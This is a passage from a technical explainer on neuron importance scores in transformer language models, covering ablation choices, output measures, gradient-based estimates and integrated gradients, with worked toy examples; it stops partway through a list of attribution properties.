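# Building a robust neuron importance score and testing it against alternatives

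## What does it mean to say that a neuron matters?

A neuron importance score measures how much a neuron, a single unit in a neural network, contributes to the network's output. Researchers use these scores to find which parts of a language model produce a given behaviour, to decide which parts they can delete to make the model smaller, and to choose where to intervene to change what the model does. This work belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs.

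*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) introduced a score for the hidden units of an image classifier and a review-sentiment classifier. Many more scores have followed, and they often rank the same neurons differently. Part of the difference is estimation error, but much of it arises because "matters" can refer to several different quantities, so two scores can differ on a neuron and both be correct.

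### What a neuron is

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a number, a logit, for every possible next token. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. In between, the model holds one vector for each token position, and every layer adds something to it. This running sum is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as

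$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

where $a^{(i)}$ is the output of layer $i$'s attention block, which carries information from one position to another, and $m^{(i)}$ is the output of its MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. At the end, a matrix converts the last state of the residual stream into logits.

The MLP block is where the neurons are. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output, without bias terms, as a sum over neurons:

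$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_u n_u\, w_{\text{out},u}, \qquad n_u = g(x \cdot w_{\text{in},u})$$

Each neuron $u$ has a vector of input weights and a vector of output weights, both as long as the residual stream. The block takes the dot product of the incoming vector $x$ with the input weights and applies a non-linear function $g$. The result is a single number, the activation $n_u$, and "neuron" refers to this value. The block then multiplies the output weights by $n_u$ and adds the result to the residual stream. In newer models with a gated MLP, such as Llama 3, $n_u$ is the product of two dot products, only one of which goes through $g$. The neuron is then the value after the multiplication, and it still has a single output vector.

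Ferrando and colleagues give the usual reason for scoring these numbers rather than some other set of directions. Without $g$, one could rotate the hidden layer, undo the rotation in the next matrix, and get exactly the same output, so no single coordinate would be special. Because $g$ acts on each coordinate separately, it prevents this. That makes individual neurons more likely to mean something but doesn't guarantee it, and many researchers prefer sparse autoencoders, which re-express the activations in a larger set of learned features.

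Arora and colleagues tested whether plain neurons are good enough units of analysis. On subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, they kept the highest-scoring neurons, replaced the others with their average values, and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb survived. About 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two, preserved nearly all of it, and replacing those neurons instead nearly abolished it. In a related comparison, circuits built from the MLP block's output coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from neurons. So for at least one narrow behaviour, it is possible to identify which neurons matter.

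### Responding to something and having an effect

In the formula for the MLP block, a neuron's input weights and $g$ determine what the neuron responds to. Its output weights, together with everything later in the network, determine how its activation affects the output.

Much work on neurons studies only what they respond to. A researcher collects the texts on which a neuron is most active, proposes a description, and tests it on new text. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses a simulator to predict the neuron's activations from the description, then grades the description by how well those predictions correlate with the true activations. A description could get a perfect grade even if the neuron had no influence on any next token. In the terms of *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), this correlation is associational evidence, and a claim about effects needs an intervention.

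A simple way to score a neuron's importance is to multiply the size of its activation by the length of its output vector. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) argues for this product because activation size shows only how strongly a neuron responds, while output length shows only how much it could influence later layers. The product also requires no gradient or choice of target output. Leaving out the target seems to be a weakness, though, because length doesn't measure direction, and a neuron can add a long vector to the residual stream that is unrelated to the output in question.

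*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) supports this with a large comparison. It used several scores to build groups of neurons, then measured the share of a million prompts that those groups could explain under causal tests. Groups built from activation size alone explained 2.72% of prompts, and weighting by output length raised this only to 2.74%. A baseline with shuffled groups did slightly better than either, and every gradient-based score did far better than the baseline. There is little evidence that the weighted score works as a general measure of effect, but it may still be useful for a narrower job, and the safety paper reports that masking its chosen neurons affects safety behaviour.

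Even "effect on the output" can be defined narrowly or broadly. A neuron's output vector adds directly to the final logits, and it also changes what later layers receive. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of grammatical agreement, blocks the routes through other MLPs when it scores a neuron, so its score counts only the effect that travels through the residual stream and attention. A score that includes all routes measures a different quantity, because it also counts the effect that passes through those MLPs.

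### Four choices behind every score

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing explanation methods all simulate the removal of something and differ in how they remove it, which behaviour of the model they examine, and how they summarise the results. Occlusion, for instance, sets one feature at a time to zero and looks at the prediction, while SHAP looks at the same prediction but averages over values the feature might have taken and over combinations of features. By mixing these options they produced more than 60 new methods. Their features are inputs, such as a patient's age, but a neuron can take a feature's place. Adding the choice of inputs to their list gives four choices, and one expression holds them all:

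$$I(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\,m(x) - m(x;\, h_S \leftarrow r_S)\,\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of inputs, $m$ is the output measure (the number read from the model's output), $S$ is the neuron or group of neurons being tested, and $r_S$ is the reference value that replaces its activation $h_S$.

A neuron's importance can be measured on one prompt or averaged over many. If a neuron makes the right answer more likely on half of the prompts and less likely on the other half, its average score can be near zero even though it affects every prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), which studied connections between model components rather than neurons, found that the causal effect of a single connection varies widely from input to input. If neurons behave similarly, a single importance score summarizes a wide range of effects.

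Arora and colleagues measure the output as a logit difference. Given "The parents", they subtract the logit of "is" from the logit of "are". A neuron that raises both logits equally scores zero. The same neuron could score well if the measure were the log probability of "are", because it takes probability away from words that aren't verbs. KL divergence would also register the neuron, since it measures how far the whole next-token distribution moves, but it wouldn't show whether the change helped.

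The reference value determines what counts as absence. Zero is simple but may be a value the neuron rarely takes on real text. Common alternatives are the neuron's mean over a dataset and its value on a matched second input, here "The parent". A neuron that merely detects that a verb should come next has the same activation on both sentences, so it scores zero with the matched input, even though replacing its activation with zero might do great damage. The two references measure different things, but sometimes give similar results. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* computed its gradient score with both and got the same top 50 neurons in the same order, with 944 of the top 1,024 in common. One likely reason is that its output measure, a difference between two verb forms, cancels much of what the two sentences share.

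Finally, neurons can be scored individually or in groups, and the group size may determine whether the scores are stable. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored neurons for their importance to reasoning on each half of its data. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.059 for single neurons, barely above chance, and 0.781 for groups of about 100. The paper concludes that single-neuron effects are too small to measure at this scale with any estimator. Arora and colleagues did get working circuits from single-neuron scores, but they studied agreement, a much narrower behaviour that can be tested with paired sentences, so the limit probably depends on the task.

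### Four neurons, three rankings

A small example shows how far apart the answers can be when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a network has four neurons and the output

$$y = \min(1,\, h_1 + h_2) + 0.3\,h_3$$

and suppose that on one input the activations are $h = (1, 1, 1, 5)$. The output is $1 + 0.3 = 1.3$. Neurons 1 and 2 do the same job, and either of them is enough to bring the first term to its ceiling of 1. Neuron 4 is very active and has no effect at all, since $h_4$ appears nowhere in the formula. In everything that follows, the input is this one, the output measure is $y$, and removing a neuron means setting it to zero.

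Activation size puts neuron 4 first, with the others tied.

Removing one neuron at a time gives a different ranking. Without neuron 1, the first term is $\min(1, 1) = 1$, so the output doesn't change, and the same is true for neuron 2. Removing neuron 3 lowers the output by 0.3, and removing neuron 4 has no effect. Neuron 3 therefore ranks first, and the other three tie at zero.

Neurons 1 and 2 do matter, because removing both lowers the output from 1.3 to 0.3. That loss of 1 is more than three times the loss from removing neuron 3. Someone who used the one-at-a-time scores to decide which neurons to remove would remove both and lose most of the output.

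The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by considering every order in which one could add the neurons to an empty network. A neuron's Shapley value is its average marginal effect over all these orders. For a set $N$ of $n$ neurons, with $v(S)$ the output when only the neurons in $S$ are present,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

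Four neurons can be added in 24 orders. Neuron 1 adds 1 to the output in the 12 orders where it comes before neuron 2, and nothing in the other 12, because the first term has already reached its ceiling. Its average is therefore 0.5, and by symmetry so is neuron 2's. Neuron 3 adds 0.3 in every order and neuron 4 adds 0. The four averages sum to 1.3, which is the output with all the neurons minus the output with none.

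| Neuron | Activation | Loss when removed alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

All three columns are correct. Activation size shows which neuron is most active. Single removal shows what the network would lose if one neuron failed and the rest kept working, so it is the right measure for deciding whether to delete exactly one neuron. The Shapley value divides credit for the output among the neurons. It would be a poor guide to that deletion, since neuron 1 has a value of 0.5 even though the network loses nothing when only that neuron is removed.

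The other choices can also change the ranking. On an input where $h_2$ is 0, removing neuron 1 alone lowers $y$ by 1. If neuron 3 has an activation of 1 on every input, replacing that activation with its mean changes nothing, so neuron 3 drops from first place to a tie at zero. If we measure only whether $y$ reaches 1, removing neuron 3 also makes no difference, because $y$ is exactly 1 without it.

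### The target effect and the method that estimates it

So far every number has been exact. Real models have thousands of neurons in each layer, and with many prompts, running every removal is often impractical, so researchers use an approximation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* separates the estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if computed exactly, from the estimator, the procedure that approximates it from data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same distinction between a causal query, such as the average effect of setting a variable to some value, and the estimator. "Target effect" is a plainer name for the estimand.

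*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) scores neurons with a gradient-based formula, which it describes as a first-order approximation to the drop in the target's probability from setting a neuron to zero. The score is meant to capture that drop, but the formula only estimates it and can be wrong.

One change to the four-neuron network is enough to make a gradient-based estimate wrong. If we change $h_2$ from 1 to 0.5, removing neuron 1 now lowers the output by 0.5. But $h_1 + h_2$ is 1.5, still above the ceiling, so a tiny change in $h_1$ has no effect and the gradient is zero. The simplest gradient-based estimate, which multiplies the gradient by the activation, therefore gives an importance of 0 when the true value is 0.5.

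When two scores that estimate the same target effect disagree, at least one of them is wrong, and running the actual removal on a sample of neurons will show which. If their target effects differ, as with single removal and the Shapley value, more data will not resolve the disagreement, and the user has to decide which quantity the task requires.

In a list of open problems from early 2023, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda raised a similar problem about measuring whether neurons are monosemantic, meaning that each responds to only one thing. He asked for a "better and more robust metric" to compare models with two different activation functions, and asked how consistent the answer would be across reasonable metrics. The existing measure checked whether the texts that most activate a neuron share a pattern. Nanda thought this was better evidence that the neuron responds strongly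 to the pattern than that it responds to nothing else.

That question is about a neuron's response rather than its effect, but it also applies to importance. "Monosemantic" and "important" are both loose words that can reasonably be measured in several ways, and a finding that holds under only one measurement may come from the choice of measurement. Importance has the advantage of a true value that an experiment can check, once the inputs, output measure, reference value and group of neurons are fixed. Consistency should not be the goal, though, because the three rankings of the four-neuron network would still disagree if every score were perfect.

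## What changes when a neuron is removed or replaced?

The most direct way to measure a neuron's effect is to run the model twice on the same prompt, overwriting the neuron's activation in the second run and letting every later layer compute as usual, then compare the outputs. This involves no approximation, so researchers usually treat it as the standard for judging faster scores. But it measures the effect of one particular replacement, and another reasonable replacement can give a very different number.

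### What to put in the neuron's place

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the main ways to remove or replace a neuron. Let $h(x)$ be the neuron's activation on input $x$, $X'$ an input drawn at random from the same set $D$ as $x$, and $x'$ a second input chosen to match $x$.

| Method | Replacement for $h(x)$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | What if the neuron added nothing? |
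| Mean ablation | $\mu = \mathbb{E}[h(X')]$ | What if it stayed at its average and ignored the input? |
| Resample ablation | $h(X')$ | What if it responded to some other input? |
| Activation patching | $h(x')$ | What if it responded to an input that differs in one known way? |
| Optimal ablation | the constant $a^*$ that does least damage | How well could the model do if the neuron carried no information about the input? |

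For the first four methods, the effect on one prompt is $m(x) - m(x;\, h \leftarrow r)$, where $r$ is the value in the table. Resampling needs an average over many draws of $X'$. Optimal ablation instead measures the smallest loss that any constant can achieve:

$$\Delta_{\text{opt}} = \min_a\, \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

Here $M(X)$ is the model's normal output, $M(X, a)$ is its output with the neuron set to $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. No formula gives the best constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

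Activation patching takes its replacement value from a matched input that shares most of its words with $x$, so the value keeps whatever the two inputs have in common. The replacement values used by the other methods contain no information about $x$.

### A neuron that never changes

If neuron 3 in the four-neuron example has an activation of 1 on every input, its zero-ablation effect is 0.3. Its effect is 0 under mean ablation, resampling and patching, because each replaces the activation with the same value, 1. Optimal ablation also gives 0, because the constant 1 reproduces the original output exactly.

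*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads, explains the difference by splitting an activation into a constant part and a part that varies with the input:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both the neuron's mean and its deviation $\delta(x)$, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. Which result is more useful depends on the purpose. Zero ablation shows the effect of deleting a neuron. For the always-on neuron, that effect is a loss of 0.3, although adding 0.3 to a later bias term would fully compensate. Mean ablation is more useful for studying how the model tells one sentence from another, since the always-on neuron can be ignored for that purpose.

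Constant activations can matter a great deal in real models. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) examined a few extremely large values in the hidden state, which are not MLP neurons, and found that they vary little relative to their averages. Setting them to zero in LLaMA2-7B made perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, infinite on three datasets. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) explains that if perplexity stays the same when the values are set to their averages instead, they are probably acting as bias terms.

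Zero and mean ablation should give similar results when the mean is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested this by ablating the 1% of units most responsive to grammatical sentences. In five models whose mean activations were near zero, the performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose means are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. However, the experiment used one mean for all units in all layers, so it doesn't show the effect of replacing each unit's activation with that unit's own mean.

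### Patching in two directions

Activation patching needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" finds the components that handle the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian version finds those that handle the language.

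With $x_c$ for the clean prompt and $x_k$ for the corrupted one, the two directions are

$$\text{noising: } m(x_c) - m(x_c;\, h \leftarrow h(x_k)) \qquad \text{denoising: } m(x_k;\, h \leftarrow h(x_c)) - m(x_k)$$

Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and shows whether the clean activation was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and shows whether that is enough to restore the behaviour.

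Heimersheim and Nanda use two simple circuits to show that corrupting a component and restoring it can give different results. If an output needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one has no effect. If either A or B is enough, corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one recovers the whole output. Neurons 1 and 2 in the four-neuron example are of the second kind. Removing either has an effect of 0, but restoring either when both start at zero has an effect of 1.

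*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a similar result for an idealised model in which ablation changes weights rather than activations. It constructs cases in which patching any one component reverses the model's decision, but ablating any one doesn't. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments could easily conclude that every component was decisive, or that none was.

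### What the output measure can hide

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and removing a neuron lowers the correct token's logit relative to the other's by 2. The table shows the effect on different measures for a prompt where the model is already confident and for one where the choice is close.

| Measure | Logit difference falls from 6 to 4 | Logit difference falls from 1 to −1 |
|---|---|---|
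| Fall in logit difference | 2 | 2 |
| Fall in probability of correct token | 0.016 | 0.462 |
| Fall in log probability of correct token | 0.016 | 1.000 |
| KL divergence from original output | 0.011 | 0.462 |

Only the logit difference gives the neuron the same score on both prompts. The other measures saturate, so even a large change in logits barely affects them when the correct token already has nearly all the probability. Accuracy is even cruder. It doesn't change on the first prompt, but on the second the answer goes from right to wrong, which makes it look as if this neuron alone determined the answer.

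The loss is usually the negative log probability of the true next token, averaged over a text. It therefore saturates in the same way, and averaging can hide rare effects. If a neuron matters for only one token in a thousand, its effect on the average loss is a thousandth of its effect on that token's loss. A neuron that causes mistakes also gets negative importance, because removing it lowers the loss. Li and Janson instead compare the ablated model's predictions with the original model's, so removing such a neuron counts as a change even when the removal corrects an error.

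KL divergence has the same property, because it is never negative. It is most useful when a researcher has no particular answer in mind.

The logit difference has weaknesses too. It ignores neurons that raise both answers' logits equally, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it can give a false positive in denoising. A corrupted prompt often makes the model confident in the wrong answer, so any damage that flattens its predictions will raise the logit difference. Checking the two logits separately can reveal this. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, since doing so takes little extra computation, and they trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree.

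### Token positions and averages

A neuron has a separate activation at every token position, so a researcher has to decide at which positions to replace the activation. Replacing it at all of them measures the neuron's total effect on the model's output for that prompt, while replacing it at one position at a time shows where the neuron acts. Averaging the single-position effects can make a neuron that acts at few positions look unimportant. If a neuron affects the output only at the subject of the sentence, and the subject is one token out of 50, the average is a fiftieth of the neuron's effect at that token.

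Averages over prompts can hide even more. Suppose a neuron's effect is proportional to the change in its activation, with a weight $w(x)$ that may differ between prompts. The average effects of zero and mean ablation are then

$$\mathbb{E}[w(x)h(x)] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[w(x)(h(x) - \mu)\big] = \text{Cov}(w, h)$$

If a neuron's weight is the same on every prompt, the covariance between its weight and activation is zero, so the average effect of mean ablation is also zero, however large the effects on individual prompts. For example, a neuron with a weight of 1 might have an activation of 2 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest. Its mean activation is then 1, so mean ablation has an effect of 1 on the first half and −1 on the second, and these cancel.

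Measuring the correct answer minus the incorrect one can prevent this. Suppose the same neuron favours "are" and is active only after plural subjects. Its weight on this difference is now 1 on plural prompts, where "are" is correct, and −1 on singular prompts, where "is" is correct. Mean ablation then has an effect of 1 on both kinds of prompt, so the average effect is also 1.

Taking absolute values before averaging also prevents cancellation, but the result shows how much the neuron changes the output in either direction, whereas a signed average shows whether the neuron helps overall. If a researcher uses only a few resampled replacements per prompt, random errors that would cancel in a signed average add up in the absolute one. Reporting both averages and the spread across prompts is therefore sensible.

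### How much these choices changed published results

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) is an early systematic comparison of these choices, using whole MLP layers and attention heads rather than neurons. Zhang and Nanda restored clean activations to runs on corrupted prompts. They corrupted the prompts either by replacing a key phrase with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", or by adding strong random noise to the phrase's input embeddings.

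An earlier study used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its middle MLP layers. With 145 pairs of factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak near layer 16 when they used noise, but hardly any peak when they swapped phrases. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped phrases, depending on how many layers they restored together.

They also studied indirect object identification, a task in which the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". They patched each attention head in GPT-2 small, averaged its effect over 500 prompts, and counted the head as detected if that effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean. For each output measure, the heads detected using noise differed from those detected using swaps. Using noise also made one head appear harmful on this task, although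 earlier work had found that the head helps.

Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise removes information and also breaks the mechanism under study. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. With noise, they gave 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the wrong one. With swaps, the attention pattern stayed the same except that the names were exchanged.

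The output measure also affected which heads were detected. One head suppresses the correct answer, so restoring it should lower that answer's probability. But the swap had already reduced the probability to about 0.03, so it could barely fall further. The head scored −0.022 and missed the detection threshold of −0.027, although the logit difference detected it. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend phrase swaps and logit differences where possible.

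Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, asked how such choices affect the evaluation of whole circuits. A circuit is a set of components that supposedly performs a task, and a common test of its faithfulness is to ablate everything else. If $d_M(x)$ is the full model's logit difference between the correct and incorrect answers, and $d_F(x)$ is the ablated model's, the score is

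$$100\% \times \frac{d_F(x)}{d_M(x)}$$

The researchers who found the circuit for indirect object identification had reported a score of 87%. Miller and colleagues varied whether they ablated components or the connections between them, whether they replaced activations with means or resampled values, and whether they treated token positions separately. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Ablating at every token position consistently gave lower scores than following the positions specified in the circuit.

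The score also changed depending on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after dividing. For example, suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the ablated model has 2 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 2.5/4.1, or 61%. Dividing first gives 50% and 500%, which average 275%. In the real data, dividing first also gave substantially higher scores, and on a few prompts the score reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

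They then used a tiny transformer built from a known program, which reports what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only positional information, which is the same for every input. The connection seems essential under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but irrelevant under resampling, which replaces it with an identical copy. Three circuit-finding algorithms had appeared to make mistakes on this model because the answer key assumed zero ablation while the algorithms used or approximated resampling. With an answer key based on resampling, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. The ablation method therefore partly defines the task, so two different circuits found with different ablation methods can both be right.

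Later work has confirmed that the ablation method affects the size of an effect, but suggests that strong findings often survive a change of method. *Beyond Importance* (2026) compared swapped, zero and mean values for 24 groups of components in GPT-2 small, and the first MLP block ranked highest with all three. This is a fairly weak test, since Zhang and Nanda note that this block has a large influence on GPT-2 whatever the task. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) provides a better test. Ablating five selected attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B reduced performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means.

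Zhang and Nanda tested only the restoring direction, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, later studied individual MLP neurons in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters. They replaced the activations of important neurons with values from a matched alternative prompt, which is the noising direction, and report similar results when using zeros or means instead. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers still often don't state the replacement value, output measure or reference distribution.

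### States the model never met in training

A more basic objection to every kind of ablation is that it can create a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Later layers didn't learn to work with that combination, so the output may get worse even if the neuron's own contribution was small. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, describes zero ablation as outside the normal distribution by construction. Replacing an activation with its mean can have the same problem. For example, a neuron whose activation is 0 half the time and 10 the other half has a mean of 5, but its activation is never 5.

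Resampling and patching reduce the problem by using values that the neuron produced on other inputs. The resulting state can still be abnormal, because a value from one prompt may never occur with the other activations from another prompt. Zhang and Nanda recommended phrase swaps partly because they keep activations within their usual distribution, but *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention, including patching, often push activations outside it. This can be harmless or change the conclusion, depending on how the later layers respond. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that interaction effects in patching grow with the distance between the original and replacement activations. If so, replacing one neuron should usually be safer than replacing a layer.

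Li and Janson designed optimal ablation with this objection in mind. They divide the damage from ablation into deletion, which is the loss of information the neuron carried, and spoofing, which is the harm done by false information in the replacement.

Suppose, for example, that the output is $\min(1, h)$ and the activation $h$ is 0 on half of the inputs and 10 on the other half, so the output is 0 or 1. Zero ablation always gives an output of 0, mean ablation sets $h$ to 5 and always gives 1, and resampling gives 0 or 1 at random. All three are wrong half the time, so their average squared error is 0.5. Setting $h$ to 0.5 instead always gives an output of 0.5, which has an average squared error of 0.25. None of these replacements carries information about the input, so the extra error of the first three comes from spoofing.

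The general proof uses the same reasoning. When a random replacement is independent of the input, its expected damage is the average of the damage from each value it might take. That average can't be lower than the damage from the best single value, so no replacement that ignores the input can do less damage than the optimal one.

Measured effects can differ greatly between ablation methods. Li and Janson measured the effects of attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 11.1% of that under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. The rank correlation between each method's results and those from patching with matched prompts was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

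This is good evidence that zero ablation overstates many effects on this task, but optimal ablation isn't a neutral standard either. Its constant depends on the chosen inputs and loss, and can supply information that is true of the whole task, which is why an always-on neuron scores zero. Optimal ablation also requires a separate search for every neuron or group, which would take a lot of compute for hundreds of thousands of neurons. Li and Janson's experiments didn't test individual neurons.

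Another solution is to train the model to handle missing parts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained a model on text with masked tokens, so that masking a token later produces an input like those in its training data. This works for input tokens, but neurons would need a different training method, and the approach can't help with a model that has already been trained.

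A simpler approach is to accept some shock and subtract it. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed a selected set $S$ by zero ablation, then removed a random set $C$ with the same number and types of components. Their measure is the extra loss of accuracy, as a share of the accuracy of the intact model:

$$\text{necessity}(S) = \frac{\text{acc}(C \text{ removed}) - \text{acc}(S \text{ removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{nothing removed})}$$

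The selected neurons ranked in the top 10% on at least half of a task's prompts. Removing them lowered performance by about 51 points more than removing a random set, though the gap was small on Boolean logic and indirect object identification. The conclusions also held with mean ablation.

Comparing selected units with random ones can change how a result looks. When *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* replaced its selected units with the mean, performance fell by 7.88%, but replacing random units lowered it by 5.82%, which makes the first drop less meaningful. The evidence is stronger for the five heads in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*. Removing them lowered the mathematics score by 40.6%, compared with about 6% for five random heads.

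Removing an equal number of random neurons may not disturb the model equally, because the selected neurons may have much larger activations, and setting those to zero moves the model further from its normal state. Neurons that are important for some other task make a stricter control. Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks and replaced them while the model performed the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points when the two tasks were of the same broad kind, such as two language tasks, and by 2.5 points when they were of different kinds. General disruption from replacing important neurons would have damaged performance in both cases.

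## How do fast scores estimate that change, and when are they wrong?

Removing neurons one at a time measures each effect exactly, but it is slow. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons (32 layers of 14,336), so removing each one separately on 100 prompts takes about 46 million forward passes, or runs of the model from input to output. Scoring each token position separately multiplies the number of passes by the number of positions. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion pairs of neuron and position for a single 1,024-token prompt in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B.

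A gradient-based score needs only 100 forward and 100 backward passes for the same 100 prompts. A backward pass works back through the layers from the output measure and gives the gradient for every neuron at once. It takes roughly twice the compute of a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about 300 forward passes. But a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in activation, while ablation usually makes a large one.

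### From a gradient to an estimate of ablation

Suppose a neuron has activation $h$ and its replacement is $r$. If the output measure $m$ changes along a straight line between the two, then

$$m(r) \approx m(h) + (r - h)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m(h) - m(r) \approx (h - r)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}$$

This is a first-order Taylor estimate of the ablation effect. Setting $r = 0$ turns the right-hand side into gradient times activation, which estimates zero ablation. Setting $r$ to the neuron's activation on a matched input $x'$ gives attribution patching, which estimates activation patching:

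$$\hat{I}_{\text{zero}} = h(x)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h} \qquad\qquad \hat{I}_{\text{patch}} = \big(h(x) - h(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}$$

For example, a neuron with a gradient of 0.2 and activations of 3 on $x$ and 2.5 on $x'$ scores $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$ with gradient times activation and $0.2 \times (3 - 2.5) = 0.1$ with attribution patching. Attribution patching needs one extra forward pass per prompt to get the activations on $x'$.

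The estimate is exact if the true relationship is a straight line between $h$ and $r$, and otherwise its error tends to grow as they move apart. Zero is often further from the current activation than a value from another prompt is, so gradient times activation, which uses zero as the replacement, should usually be less accurate than an estimate that uses a value from another prompt. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested gradient estimates on attention heads with both kinds of replacement. The median error was larger for zeros in four of five settings, and in GPT-2 small it was 13.2% for zeros and 4.9% for values from other prompts.

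The estimate also depends on whether one takes the gradient before or after the neuron's activation function $g$. Replacing the input to $g$ has the same true effect as replacing its output with the corresponding value. The estimates differ because the one taken before $g$ also approximates $g$ by a straight line. Kramár and colleagues therefore use the value after $g$.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

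Integrated gradients tries to fix the straight-line assumption by averaging the gradient over many points between the reference values and the actual activations. If $h$ and $r$ are now lists with one entry for each neuron, neuron $i$ gets the score

$$\text{IG}_i = (h_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial h_i}\big(r + \alpha(h - r)\big)\,d\alpha$$

Researchers approximate the integral with an average over perhaps 10 points, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. The scores add up to $m(h) - m(r)$, the total change in output when every neuron on the list goes from its reference value to its actual activation. This property is called completeness.

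Some versions move only one neuron along the path and others move all of them together. The difference is easy to see in the four-neuron network, where $y = \min(1, h_1 + h_2) + 0.3h_3$. If $h_1 = 1$, $h_2 = 0.5$ and the reference values are zero, the first two neurons get these scores:

| Score | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss when removed alone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
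| Integrated gradients, one neuron moving | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, all moving together | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |

Integrating the gradient while moving one neuron from its original value to its ablated value gives the exact ablation effect, because the integral of a gradient along a path equals the change between the path's endpoints. Zhang and Wang therefore treat this score as the most accurate an approximation could be. But it takes about 10 forward and backward passes per neuron, while ablating the neuron takes one forward pass, so there is little reason to use it on single neurons.

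Moving all the neurons together takes far less compute, because the same 10 passes score the whole list. But the scores no longer estimate the effect of removing a single neuron. They divide the total loss of 1 between two neurons whose separate removals cause losses of 0.5 and 0, so more integration steps would not bring the scores closer to the ablation effects.

Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a short post on integrated gradients, gives the usual argument for the method. It lists four properties that an attribution should have:

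- two networks that compute the same function get the same scores;
- the scores are complete;
- a variable with no influence scores zero;
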